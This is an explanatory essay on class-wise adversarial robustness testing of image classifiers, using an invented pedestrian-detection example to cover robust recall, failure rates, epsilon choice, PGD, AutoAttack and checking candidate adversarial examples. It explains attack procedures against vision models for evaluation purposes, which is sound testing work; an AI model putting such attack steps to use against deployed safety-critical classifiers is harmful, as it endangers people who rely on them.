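# Class-wise robustness analysis: what adversarial examples and failure-free samples show about a safety-critical classifier

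## Classifiers, small input changes and three meanings of robustness

Class-wise robustness analysis studies, for each class separately, how easily small changes to an input cause a classifier to make an error. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph of a road as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers showed in 2004 that small changes could cause errors in simple spam filters, and in 2013 they found the same weakness in deep networks that classify images.

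The weakness matters most where some errors do far more harm than others. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for empty road may kill someone, while one that mistakes empty road for a vehicle will mostly just brake unnecessarily. Yet testers almost always report robustness as a single number for the whole test set, as Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) point out in *GF-Score*, and a driving system can score well on that measure with almost no robustness on pedestrians.

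### Scores and the size of a change

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a grey-scale image has one intensity per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three. The network computes a raw score (a logit) for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people often read as probabilities. The class with the highest number wins:

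C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

Here x is the image, F(x)ᵢ is the score of class i, and C(x) is the predicted label. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the same class has the highest score before and after it. The label is the same whether that score is slightly or far above the others.

For example, a camera pointed at a pedestrian might produce a four-pixel image with values 0.52 and 0.50 in the top row and 0.54 and 0.50 in the bottom row. A toy classifier with two classes adds the left-hand pixels to get the pedestrian score (1.06) and the right-hand pixels to get the empty-road score (1.00). It outputs "pedestrian" because that score is higher by 0.06.

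A perturbation δ is a list of numbers to add to the pixels, which gives a changed image x′ = x + δ. A norm is a rule for the size of δ, and two norms do most of the work in this field:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

Changing one pixel by 0.04 is a change of size 0.04 in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. Changing all four pixels by 0.02 is a change of 0.02 in L-infinity but still 0.04 in L2. The gap widens with the number of pixels changed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 (four steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale) is a change of about 0.0157 in L-infinity and 6.1 in L2. A value of epsilon, the largest change allowed, can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is also given.

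The perturbation set of x contains all the changed versions of x that a robustness claim covers. It is usually a norm ball, the set of valid images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, but it can be defined in other ways. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car photograph that should keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

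### Adversarial examples

Let y be the true label of x. An adversarial example is an x′ in the perturbation set of x for which C(x) = y, C(x′) ≠ y, and the true label of x′ is still y. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) uses the same elements in its formal definition but omits the clause about the true label. That clause corresponds to NIST's condition that people still recognise the changed image as a member of its original class. In practice, testers rarely relabel every changed image and rely on a small epsilon to keep the true label the same.

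Definitions of an adversarial example vary between papers. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) lists three in common use. They require the prediction on the changed input x′ to differ from the prediction on x, the true label of x, or the true label of x′. All three pick out the same inputs if the classifier classifies x correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. They can differ if the classifier is wrong about x, or if the change is big enough to turn the picture into something else.

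The toy classifier has an adversarial example at epsilon 4/255 in L-infinity. Darkening both left-hand pixels by 4/255 and brightening both right-hand pixels by the same amount lowers the pedestrian score to about 1.029 and raises the empty-road score to about 1.031. An attack is an optimising search for such a change. It is targeted if it seeks one chosen wrong class, called the target class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

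### Local robustness, critical epsilon and robust recall

An input is locally robust at epsilon if no adversarial example lies within epsilon of it. The usual formal version, which appears in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), is

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies C(x′) = C(x).

This formula requires only that the label stay the same, so a network that labels every image "empty road" would satisfy it at every input. A safety claim therefore has to require correctness separately. The property also applies to one input at a time, and as *gRoMA* (2023) notes, robustness around one point does not imply robustness around any other.

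Critical epsilon, written ε*(x), is the largest epsilon at which x is locally robust. In the toy case, the worst L-infinity change of size ε subtracts ε from each left-hand pixel and adds ε to each right-hand one, which cuts the lead by 4ε. The lead is 0.06, so the scores tie at ε = 0.015 and any larger change can flip the label. The critical epsilon is therefore 0.015. The same calculation in L2 gives 0.03.

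*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) lists other names for critical epsilon, including "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound". It also relates critical epsilon to the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change that causes an error. In theory, the difference between the two is indistinguishably small. In practice, people bound critical epsilon from both sides. An adversarial example of size d shows that it is at most d, and a proof of local robustness at a given epsilon shows that it is at least that epsilon.

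Robust recall brings this up to the level of a class. Ordinary recall is the share of a class's inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust recall at epsilon is the share that it gets right and that are also locally robust at epsilon. For class k with nₖ inputs,

Rₖ(ε) = (number of inputs x in class k with C(x) = k and ε*(x) ≥ ε) / nₖ.

Robust recall equals plain recall at epsilon zero, and it can only stay level or fall as epsilon grows. Bosman and colleagues object to reporting robust accuracy, the analogous measure for a whole test set, at only one epsilon. Someone has to choose that epsilon in advance, perhaps without knowing enough to do so, and two networks with similar robust accuracy at that epsilon may differ a lot in how much more their inputs could change before being misclassified. The same objection applies to robust recall, and it is a good reason to draw up a class profile,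 a table or set of curves that shows each class's vulnerability over a range of epsilon.

### Failure rate

All the quantities so far concern the worst change in the perturbation set. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring how common the bad changes are. Their method needs a stated distribution p over changed inputs, for instance the uniform distribution over the norm ball. For a correctly classified x, the failure rate is then the probability that a draw from p causes an error:

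φ(x) = P(C(x′) ≠ y), with x′ drawn from p.

Some papers call this adversarial density. The "attack failure rate" that Mu and Lim discuss sounds similar but refers to attacks that find no adversarial example.

The toy image's failure rate can be calculated exactly if each of the four pixels shifts independently and uniformly by up to 4/255 in either direction. The shifts can cut the lead by at most 16/255, about 0.0627, and an error needs a cut of more than 0.06, so all four pixels must land very near their worst values at once. If uᵢ is the distance of pixel i from its worst value, as a fraction of its full 8/255 range, an error happens only if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ < 0.0875, which has probability 0.0875⁴/24, or about 1 in 409,000. A run of 2,000 random draws would have roughly a 0.5 percent chance of hitting an error, even though an adversarial example exists.

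The failure rate depends as much on the distribution of input changes as on epsilon. If the camera's only fault is to brighten or darken the whole image evenly, both scores in the toy example change by the same amount, so the lead stays the same and the failure rate is zero.

### Three questions and what their answers imply

People use "robust" for the answer to any of these:

- Existence: is there an adversarial example within epsilon of this input?
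- Search: did this attack find one?
- Rate: how often does a random perturbation from a stated distribution cause an error?

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes whether adversarial examples exist from how often they occur. Mu and Lim distinguish whether an adversarial example exists from whether a search finds one. Much of the confusion in robustness claims comes from testing one of these three things and reporting another.

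Any x′ that meets the definition proves that an adversarial example exists, whether it came from a sophisticated attack or a lucky random sample. Mu and Lim say that when an attack runs out of steps without finding one, we learn nothing about whether one exists. That is logically correct, though a failed search by a strong attack may still be some evidence, though not proof, that there is none. Checking every neighbour of an input is infeasible, since by their count even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ of them. Complete verification instead reasons about the network's arithmetic. Given enough time, it either proves local robustness or returns an adversarial example, but it can take a very long time.

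If no adversarial example exists, the failure rate is zero under every distribution that stays inside the perturbation set, so a failure rate above zero proves that one exists. Knowing that one exists reveals very little about the rate, as the 1 in 409,000 figure shows. A successful attack doesn't estimate the rate either, because it searches specifically for failures.

A failure rate of zero does not always mean that no adversarial example exists. Webb and colleagues treat a rate of exactly zero as the counterpart of formal verification, which works if the distribution reaches every part of the perturbation set. If the distribution is uniform over a norm ball and the scores vary continuously, any adversarial example on which a wrong class strictly leads is surrounded by others. Together they fill some volume, so the rate is above zero, even if it is minute. Under the even-brightness distribution,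 however, the toy image has both a zero rate and an adversarial example. Testers also cannot observe a zero rate directly. A sample with no failures supports only an upper limit on the rate, the zero-failure bound.

Researchers disagree about which question deserves the most attention. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the rate is below a threshold. Zhao agrees for systems in benign surroundings and leaves worst-case analysis mainly to security. Wang, Webb and Rainforth describe two hypothetical networks for reading medical scans that rank differently under the two views. One is fully robust on 80 percent of images, but random noise often fools it on the rest. The other withstands 95 percent of random perturbations overall but is fully robust on far fewer images. They would prefer the second if the only threat is noise from the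 scanner. Mu and Lim object that the probabilistic view introduces a tolerance level that itself needs justifying.

The usefulness of the failure rate seems to depend on where the input changes come from. If they come from sensors and someone can defend the chosen distribution, the rate is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. A low rate gives little assurance if a person may choose the change or if nobody knows the distribution.

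### An invented road classifier

An invented road-scene classifier has four classes, with 100 correctly classified test images in each. A tester runs an attack on every image at an L-infinity epsilon of 4/255 and, separately, draws 2,000 random perturbations of every image at the same epsilon.

| Class | Images | Images the attack breaks | Random perturbations | Errors they cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
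| Pedestrian | 100 | 37 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 100 | 52 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 100 | 11 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Empty road | 100 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |
| All | 400 | 100 | 800,000 | 0 |

The two halves of this table are compatible. The attack showed that adversarial examples exist for 37 of the 100 pedestrian images. The other 63 may also have them, so 63 percent is an upper bound on robust recall for this set of images, not an estimate of it. The upper bound for all pedestrian images would be lower, because the tester left out those that the classifier already gets wrong. With an ordinary recall of 90 percent, for example, it would be about 57 percent. Neither the attack nor the random draws have shown that the empty-road images are locally robust.

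Across all classes, the attack breaks 100 of the 400 images, so the invented classifier "survives" on 75 percent. A different classifier that lost 25 images in every class would get the same 75 percent. As Shah and colleagues show for their own score, the overall figure is exactly the average of the class figures, each weighted by that class's share of the test set. It therefore depends heavily on the mix of classes. Suppose the 400 images instead matched a quiet drive, with 10 pedestrians, 10 cyclists, 80 vehicles and 300 stretches of empty road. At the same class rates, the attack would break about 18 of them, and the overall figure would rise to roughly 96 percent with no change to the classifier.

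Shah and colleagues suggest also reporting the score of the worst class, which extra images of empty road cannot raise. Here the worst class is cyclist, at 48 percent. This score is a better summary than the average, but it may not reflect the class that someone cares about most. If a retrained version failed on ten more pedestrian images and its results on cyclists did not change, the worst-class score would stay at 48 percent.

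## Stating the claim: which changes, which epsilon range and which errors

The 37 broken pedestrian images in the invented test count against the claim that no L-infinity change of up to 4/255 makes the classifier give a correctly classified pedestrian image any wrong label. A tester who had allowed glare, stopped at 2/255 or counted only pedestrians labelled as empty road might have got a different number from the same network. Testers should settle these choices before the test, because anyone who makes them afterwards can pick the ones that give the best result. The choice of epsilon values can even reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that for any two finite sets of epsilon values with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers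 for which the first classifier does better at every epsilon in one set and the second does better at every epsilon in the other.

### Choosing the perturbation set

A norm ball is the easiest perturbation set to write down, but it lets every pixel move independently, which few real disturbances do.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, compared three sets on a prototype Airbus network that sorts small greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object):

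- Noise: any change within an L-infinity ball of radius ε.
- Brightness: the same shift b for every pixel, x′ = x + b, with |b| ≤ β.
- Contrast: a stretch or squeeze around a fixed mean value μ, x′ = μ + c(x − μ), with |c − 1| ≤ γ.

They found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to the other two changes. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because a brightness shift of size β is also an L-infinity change of size β. The brightness set is a line inside the noise ball, so no network can be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size. A claim about "robustness at 0.1" therefore needs to include the type of change as well as the number.

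Norm balls are a poor fit for many physical changes. A patch of glare that turns a dark pixel white changes it by nearly 1, and an L-infinity ball that large contains almost every possible image. Norm bounds also cannot directly model a change of camera viewpoint, according to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026). The usual alternative is to describe the change by its own parameters. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers continuous changes, such as colour shift, and discrete changes, such as occlusion. In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024), simulated rain has six parameters: opaqueness, size, density, blur, angle and speed. Glare on the invented road classifier could have a position, a radius and an intensity, each with its own limit instead of a single epsilon.

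Glare can also be deliberate. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks that use projectors, lasers and shadows against traffic-sign classifiers.

If a change can't be described with equations, a model may still be able to learn the set of possible altered images from pairs of original and changed images. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) takes this approach, using a generator network to turn the points of a norm ball in a latent space into altered images. The resulting claim covers only the images the generator can produce, so a tester also has to compare those images with real examples of the change.

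Many classifiers take measurements that constrain one another, instead of pixels. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write these constraints as g(x′) ≤ b and count an attack as successful only if the changed input satisfies them. In credit scoring, for instance, an attack can't raise only an applicant's income, because the debt-to-income ratio would have to change too.

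Images have a simpler constraint, the range of legal pixel values. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, drew random perturbations of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they ignored the pixel limits while drawing, they had to reject essentially every sample. Moving each illegal value to the nearest legal one avoided these rejections but made the draws non-uniform. Such draws can still find errors, but their failure rate no longer directly estimates the share of legal perturbations that cause errors.

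### Deciding which errors count

In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) distinguish "one-to-any" robustness, where any wrong label counts as an error, from "one-to-one" robustness, where only one target class does. They make this distinction because some errors are far worse than others, such as reading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign rather than as 120 km/h.

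Let ε*ₜ(x) be the largest epsilon at which no allowed change makes the classifier output class t. The critical epsilon for any error is then the smallest of these values:

ε*(x) = min ε*ₜ(x), taken over all wrong classes t.

A claim about one target class is weaker than a claim about all errors. In the invented test, the figure of 37 counts errors of every kind. To find out how many pedestrians the classifier could mistake for empty road, a tester has to search for that error specifically. Recording each image's wrong label would not be enough, because an attack that stopped when an image became "cyclist" might also have been able to change it to "empty road".

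Deciding which target classes are dangerous requires knowledge of the whole car. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist may be tolerable if the car brakes for both, but not if it predicts their paths differently.

### Monotonicity in epsilon

Norm balls around the same image are nested. If ε₁ ≤ ε₂, every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁ also satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₂. Two rules follow:

- An adversarial example found at 2/255 is also an adversarial example at 4/255.
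- A proof of local robustness at 4/255 is also a proof at 2/255.

Neither rule works in reverse. An adversarial example of size 4/255 does not show whether a smaller one exists, and a proof of robustness at 2/255 does not show whether the classifier is robust at 4/255. Both rules also apply only when the image, classifier, norm and definition of error stay the same.

Monotonicity saves a lot of computation. Elboher and colleagues checked combinations of noise and brightness on a grid. When they found an adversarial example, they could mark all larger combinations as unsafe, and when they proved a combination safe, they could mark all smaller ones as safe too. They deduced 59 percent of the results this way without running the verifier. Bosman and colleagues used a much finer grid of 400 epsilon values per image, from 0.001 to just under 0.8 in steps of 0.002. A binary search needs to check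 only about nine of them.

The rule is also useful for attacks. An attack may fail at 4/255 on an image that it broke at 2/255, because the search went differently. The tester should then count the image as broken at both. The rule does not always hold for failure rates, since a larger set can contain a smaller proportion of errors.

### Why one epsilon can mislead

Two of the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied have almost the same robust accuracy at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.012, but not at 0.04:

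| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.012 | Robust accuracy at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| mnist_relu_4_1024 | 93.9% | 71.9% |

Someone who tested only at epsilon 0.012 would choose mnist-net, which leads by 0.9 points there but trails by 31.5 points at 0.04. These figures cover all ten digits together, but the curves of two classes can cross in the same way, so pedestrians could look safer than cyclists at one epsilon and less safe at another.

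Reversals also occur within the range of epsilons that researchers normally use. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, gave the lowest error of the four at 1/255 (38 percent) and the highest at 8/255 (92 percent). Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found the same instability in newer models. Of their 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking as the L2 epsilon changed. The ranking also changed with the norm, and the model that ranked first in L-infinity fell into the bottom half in the other three norms they tried.

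Twelve of the 22 conference papers from 2019 and 2020 that Risse and colleagues reviewed reported a single epsilon. Researchers customarily use certain values, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for such choices. Using customary values makes papers easier to compare, but custom is a weak basis for a safety claim about a road camera.

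### The ends of the range

If epsilon is too small, every class looks safe, and the test cannot distinguish fragile classes from robust ones. In the extreme case, an 8-bit image has no neighbours closer than 1/255 in L-infinity, so any correctly classified image passes a test with a smaller epsilon.

If epsilon is too large, at most one class can have robust recall above zero, however good the network is. For example, every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image. At an L-infinity epsilon of 0.5, all perturbation sets therefore contain that grey image, and the classifier can give it only one label. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes the same problem in training, where too large an epsilon makes it optimal to predict the majority class every time. To avoid this, the paper uses three epsilons between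 the extremes, chosen by how far each one lowers the best accuracy that any model could achieve under attack.

Changes much smaller than 0.5 may alter the true label. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judges that changes to CIFAR-10 images become visible above 16/255 and make the class unrecognisable to people above 30/255. The limit depends on the images. For greyscale pictures of tissue, *SORA* (2026) reduces epsilon from its usual 8/255 to 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing the label.

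*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that demanding robustness past this limit does harm because it rewards a network for ignoring real differences. For example, in an experiment in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers changed a limited number of pixels in MNIST images to try to make people read a different digit. On the images where this worked, a network trained to resist perturbations agreed with people 38 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an ordinary network.

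The distance between classes roughly limits how large epsilon can be. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest two images with different labels in several datasets. In L-infinity, it was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Once epsilon reaches half that distance, the midpoint between the two images is in both perturbation sets and cannot have both labels. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255. The epsilon values in common use are mostly below such limits. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that classes in four image datasets were three to seven times the usual epsilon apart.

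This ceiling is probably too high for road scenes. Erasing a distant pedestrian could take a much smaller pixel change than the distance to the nearest empty-road photograph in the dataset. The ceiling also doesn't indicate which epsilon to train with. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the training epsilon that gave the best overall accuracy was about twice the separation-based value on a simple two-dimensional dataset and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

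### Leaving out regions near an expected boundary

Downing and Bultan test the regions around many labelled images at once, and these regions can overlap. If a misclassified sample lies within the chosen radius of two images with different labels, they treat its true label as uncertain and do not count it as an error. In 20-minute runs on three networks, at radii large enough to cause overlaps, this rule removed 279 of 15,573 reported errors, 342 of 12,098 and 184 of 5,158, or about 2 to 4 percent.

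The rule is sensible for distinguishing cats from dogs but risky for detecting pedestrians. Two photographs of the same street, one with a small figure in the distance and one without, may be close in pixel distance. The rule could then exclude a missed pedestrian, the error that matters most, even where anyone looking at the picture would still see the figure. The error count can also fall as the radius grows, because an error counted at a small radius may lie inside an overlap at a larger one and be excluded. A tester who uses the rule should at least report the number of exclusions for each class and have people check those from the critical class.

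### One epsilon for all classes, or a claim about one class

The mathematics does not require a shared epsilon. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) gives every data point its own limit εᵢ, with a common limit as a special case. There is a reasonable case for separate limits, since a change that barely marks a nearby vehicle might erase a distant pedestrian. But sensor noise does not depend on what is in front of the camera, which favors a shared limit. Separate limits can also be abused, because shrinking a class's epsilon can raise its robust recall but never lower it.

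It seems best to compare all classes on the same grid of epsilon values and to justify any class-specific limit separately, with evidence about when the true label changes. For the invented classifier, a grid from 1/255 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255 would include the original 4/255 and show whether the order of the classes depends on that choice. People would still need to check images of the smallest pedestrians at 8/255.

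A tester can also make a claim about the critical class alone. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, call this asymmetric robustness. They consider two classes, of which class 1 is "sensitive", and require that for an input x in class 1

f(x + δ) = 1 for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r.

They don't require this guarantee for class 2. In their main example, spam filtering, a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and never the opposite, so guarantees for ordinary mail would be wasted effort. Narrowing the problem also let them design networks for which r has a simple formula that is quick to compute.

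A classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy this claim, just as it can satisfy the formula for local robustness. Pfrommer and colleagues' classifier outputs class 1 whenever g(x) + τ > 0, where g(x) is a score and τ is an adjustable threshold. As τ grows, class 1 becomes more robust, but accuracy on class 2 falls to zero. They therefore also report class 2's ordinary accuracy, and compare classifiers at the τ where both classes have equal ordinary accuracy.

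For the road classifier, an asymmetric claim is justified more by the harm that different errors cause than by an attacker's goals. A claim about pedestrians alone would also need to state how often the classifier reports pedestrians on empty roads. These false detections affect safety too, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

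## Finding an adversarial example and establishing what it shows

Once a tester has specified the claim, they look for inputs that disprove it. Most attacks use the network's gradient to choose which changes to try, and some use only the scores the network returns.

### Projected gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the true class gets a low score. The usual loss is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the softmax value of the true class. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

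The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sgn(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and sgn replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 according to its sign (or 0 if the entry is zero). Π is the projection onto the perturbation set. In L-infinity, it moves any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. The sign is the right direction in L-infinity because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. In L2, ε limits the total size of the change across all pixels, so the step follows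 the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

The tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.01, which doesn't reach the edge of a set with epsilon 4/255 (about 0.0157). Very large steps can jump back and forth over a good solution. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, so a high step count doesn't show that an attack is strong.

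A restart runs the search again from another random point in the perturbation set. The loss can have many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher peaks. But a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the predicted label of an image near the boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered one network's accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 percent. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9 percent, but this was measured on a subset of 1,000 images, so chance may explain part of the drop.

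### One step by hand

Suppose a classifier sees only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its pedestrian score exceeds its empty-road score by

m = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2.

It outputs "pedestrian" when this lead is positive. The image (0.60, 0.40) shows a pedestrian and has a lead of 0.20, so the classifier is right. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is

∇L = −(2, −3) / (1 + eᵐ).

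At m = 0.20 the gradient is about (−0.90, 1.35), and its signs are (−1, +1). The attack should therefore darken the first pixel and brighten the second. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.03, it proceeds as follows:

| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | Lead m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.598 |
| After step 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.10 | 0.744 |
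| Step 2, after projection | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The first step doesn't change the label. The second leaves both pixels 0.06 from their original values, so the projection brings them back to within 0.05 of those values. The lead is still negative after the projection, and the classifier outputs "empty road".

A single step of size 0.05 would have reached the same point, because a linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network the signs can change along the way, so the attack takes several steps. For a linear classifier, the critical epsilon can also be computed exactly. A change of size ε cuts the lead by at most 5ε, so the critical epsilon here is 0.20/5 = 0.04.

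### Searching with queries alone

A tester who can't see inside a network can still send it images and read the scores. The simplest search tries random changes. For the two-pixel image, moving each pixel up or down by 0.05 gives four combinations, one of which causes an error. This search is impractical for an image with 150,528 values, because each added value doubles the number of combinations.

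Practical methods use the classifier's scores to improve the attack step by step. Square Attack, one of the best known, repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error. It needs several thousand queries but no gradient. Another approach is to build adversarial examples against a similar network and try them on the classifier itself.

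Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) point out in *ATLAS-AL* that query-only attacks usually stop after one or a few failures. Their method attempts the much harder task of mapping the whole failing region. It fits a statistical model to the scores and uses the model's predictions to choose new queries. They tested it on 100-dimensional mathematical functions, with 650 queries and a failing region set to 5 percent of the space. On two of these functions, the fitted model recognised only about a fifth of the failing points at its best setting.

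### AutoAttack

Testers often chose weak settings or relied on one kind of attack, and so overestimated robustness. In March 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
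- FAB, aimed at the same nine classes, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the three gradient-based attacks takes 100 steps. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

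In its untargeted form, the second loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the true class's logit, the maximum covers the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes neither the label nor this loss, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which is one form of gradient masking. The invented road classifier has only three wrong classes, so its tester would have to reduce the nine targets to three.

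AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models with no random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model shows why they combined different attacks. It classified 79.28 percent of unchanged images correctly, and FAB broke none of those. The two versions of APGD lowered accuracy to 39.99 and 32.34 percent, Square Attack to 20.44 percent, and all four together to 18.50 percent.

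Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is still used as one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. But it is no longer clearly the strongest attack. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks that search for the smallest harmful change, and tested them on 13 models that they had not used to choose the combinations. With up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity.

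The margins in L-infinity were small. AutoAttack scored above 98 percent for all 13 models on the researchers' measure of closeness to the best known result. The measure is probably also biased toward the new combinations, because it defines the best known result by the pool of attacks they were drawn from. A better reason to use the combinations is that they return a distance for each image, whereas AutoAttack only reports success or failure at one epsilon.

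The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared implementations of the same attacks on a similar measure. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. A tester should therefore first check the software by running the attack on a public model with a known result.

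### Confirming a candidate

A faulty attack can miss adversarial examples, but proper checks will reject any false ones it produces. The checks need only the original image, the changed image and the classifier, so it doesn't matter how the candidate was found. A tester should confirm four things before reporting a candidate.

The classifier must get the original image right, and the test of this must use the original file and the complete system. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts against ordinary recall and provides no evidence about the effect of the change.

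The change must still be within epsilon, and still cause the error, after the candidate is converted into a real image. Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, while ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that an image classification system includes a step that converts these whole numbers into the network's inputs. An attack on the network alone skips that step, and its result may no longer meet both conditions once converted back into an image.

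Both problems can occur in the two-pixel example. The original pixels are 153 and 102 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack moved them to 140.25 and 114.75. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 140 and 115, each 13 steps from its original value. That is a change of 13/255, or about 0.051, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. Rounding towards the original values instead gives 141 and 114. The change is 12/255, or about 0.047, and the lead is still negative at about −0.035, so this candidate passes.

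If an attack had stopped just past the boundary, at a change of 0.0405 per pixel (about 10.3 steps), rounding would reduce the change to 10 steps and restore the correct label. This problem most affects attacks that look for the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner therefore count a success only after rounding. If rounding has weakened an example, they repair it by searching nearby images with whole-number pixel values, changing one pixel at a time.

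If the original is an 8-bit image and epsilon is a whole number of 1/255 steps, such as 4/255, rounding can't push a change over the limit. However, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *DMS* that the loss of precision when saving an image markedly weakens attacks. They note that JPEG compression discards information, unlike PNG compression. The safest procedure is to clip the values to the legal range, round them, save the image as a PNG, reload it, measure its difference from the original file, and classify it again.

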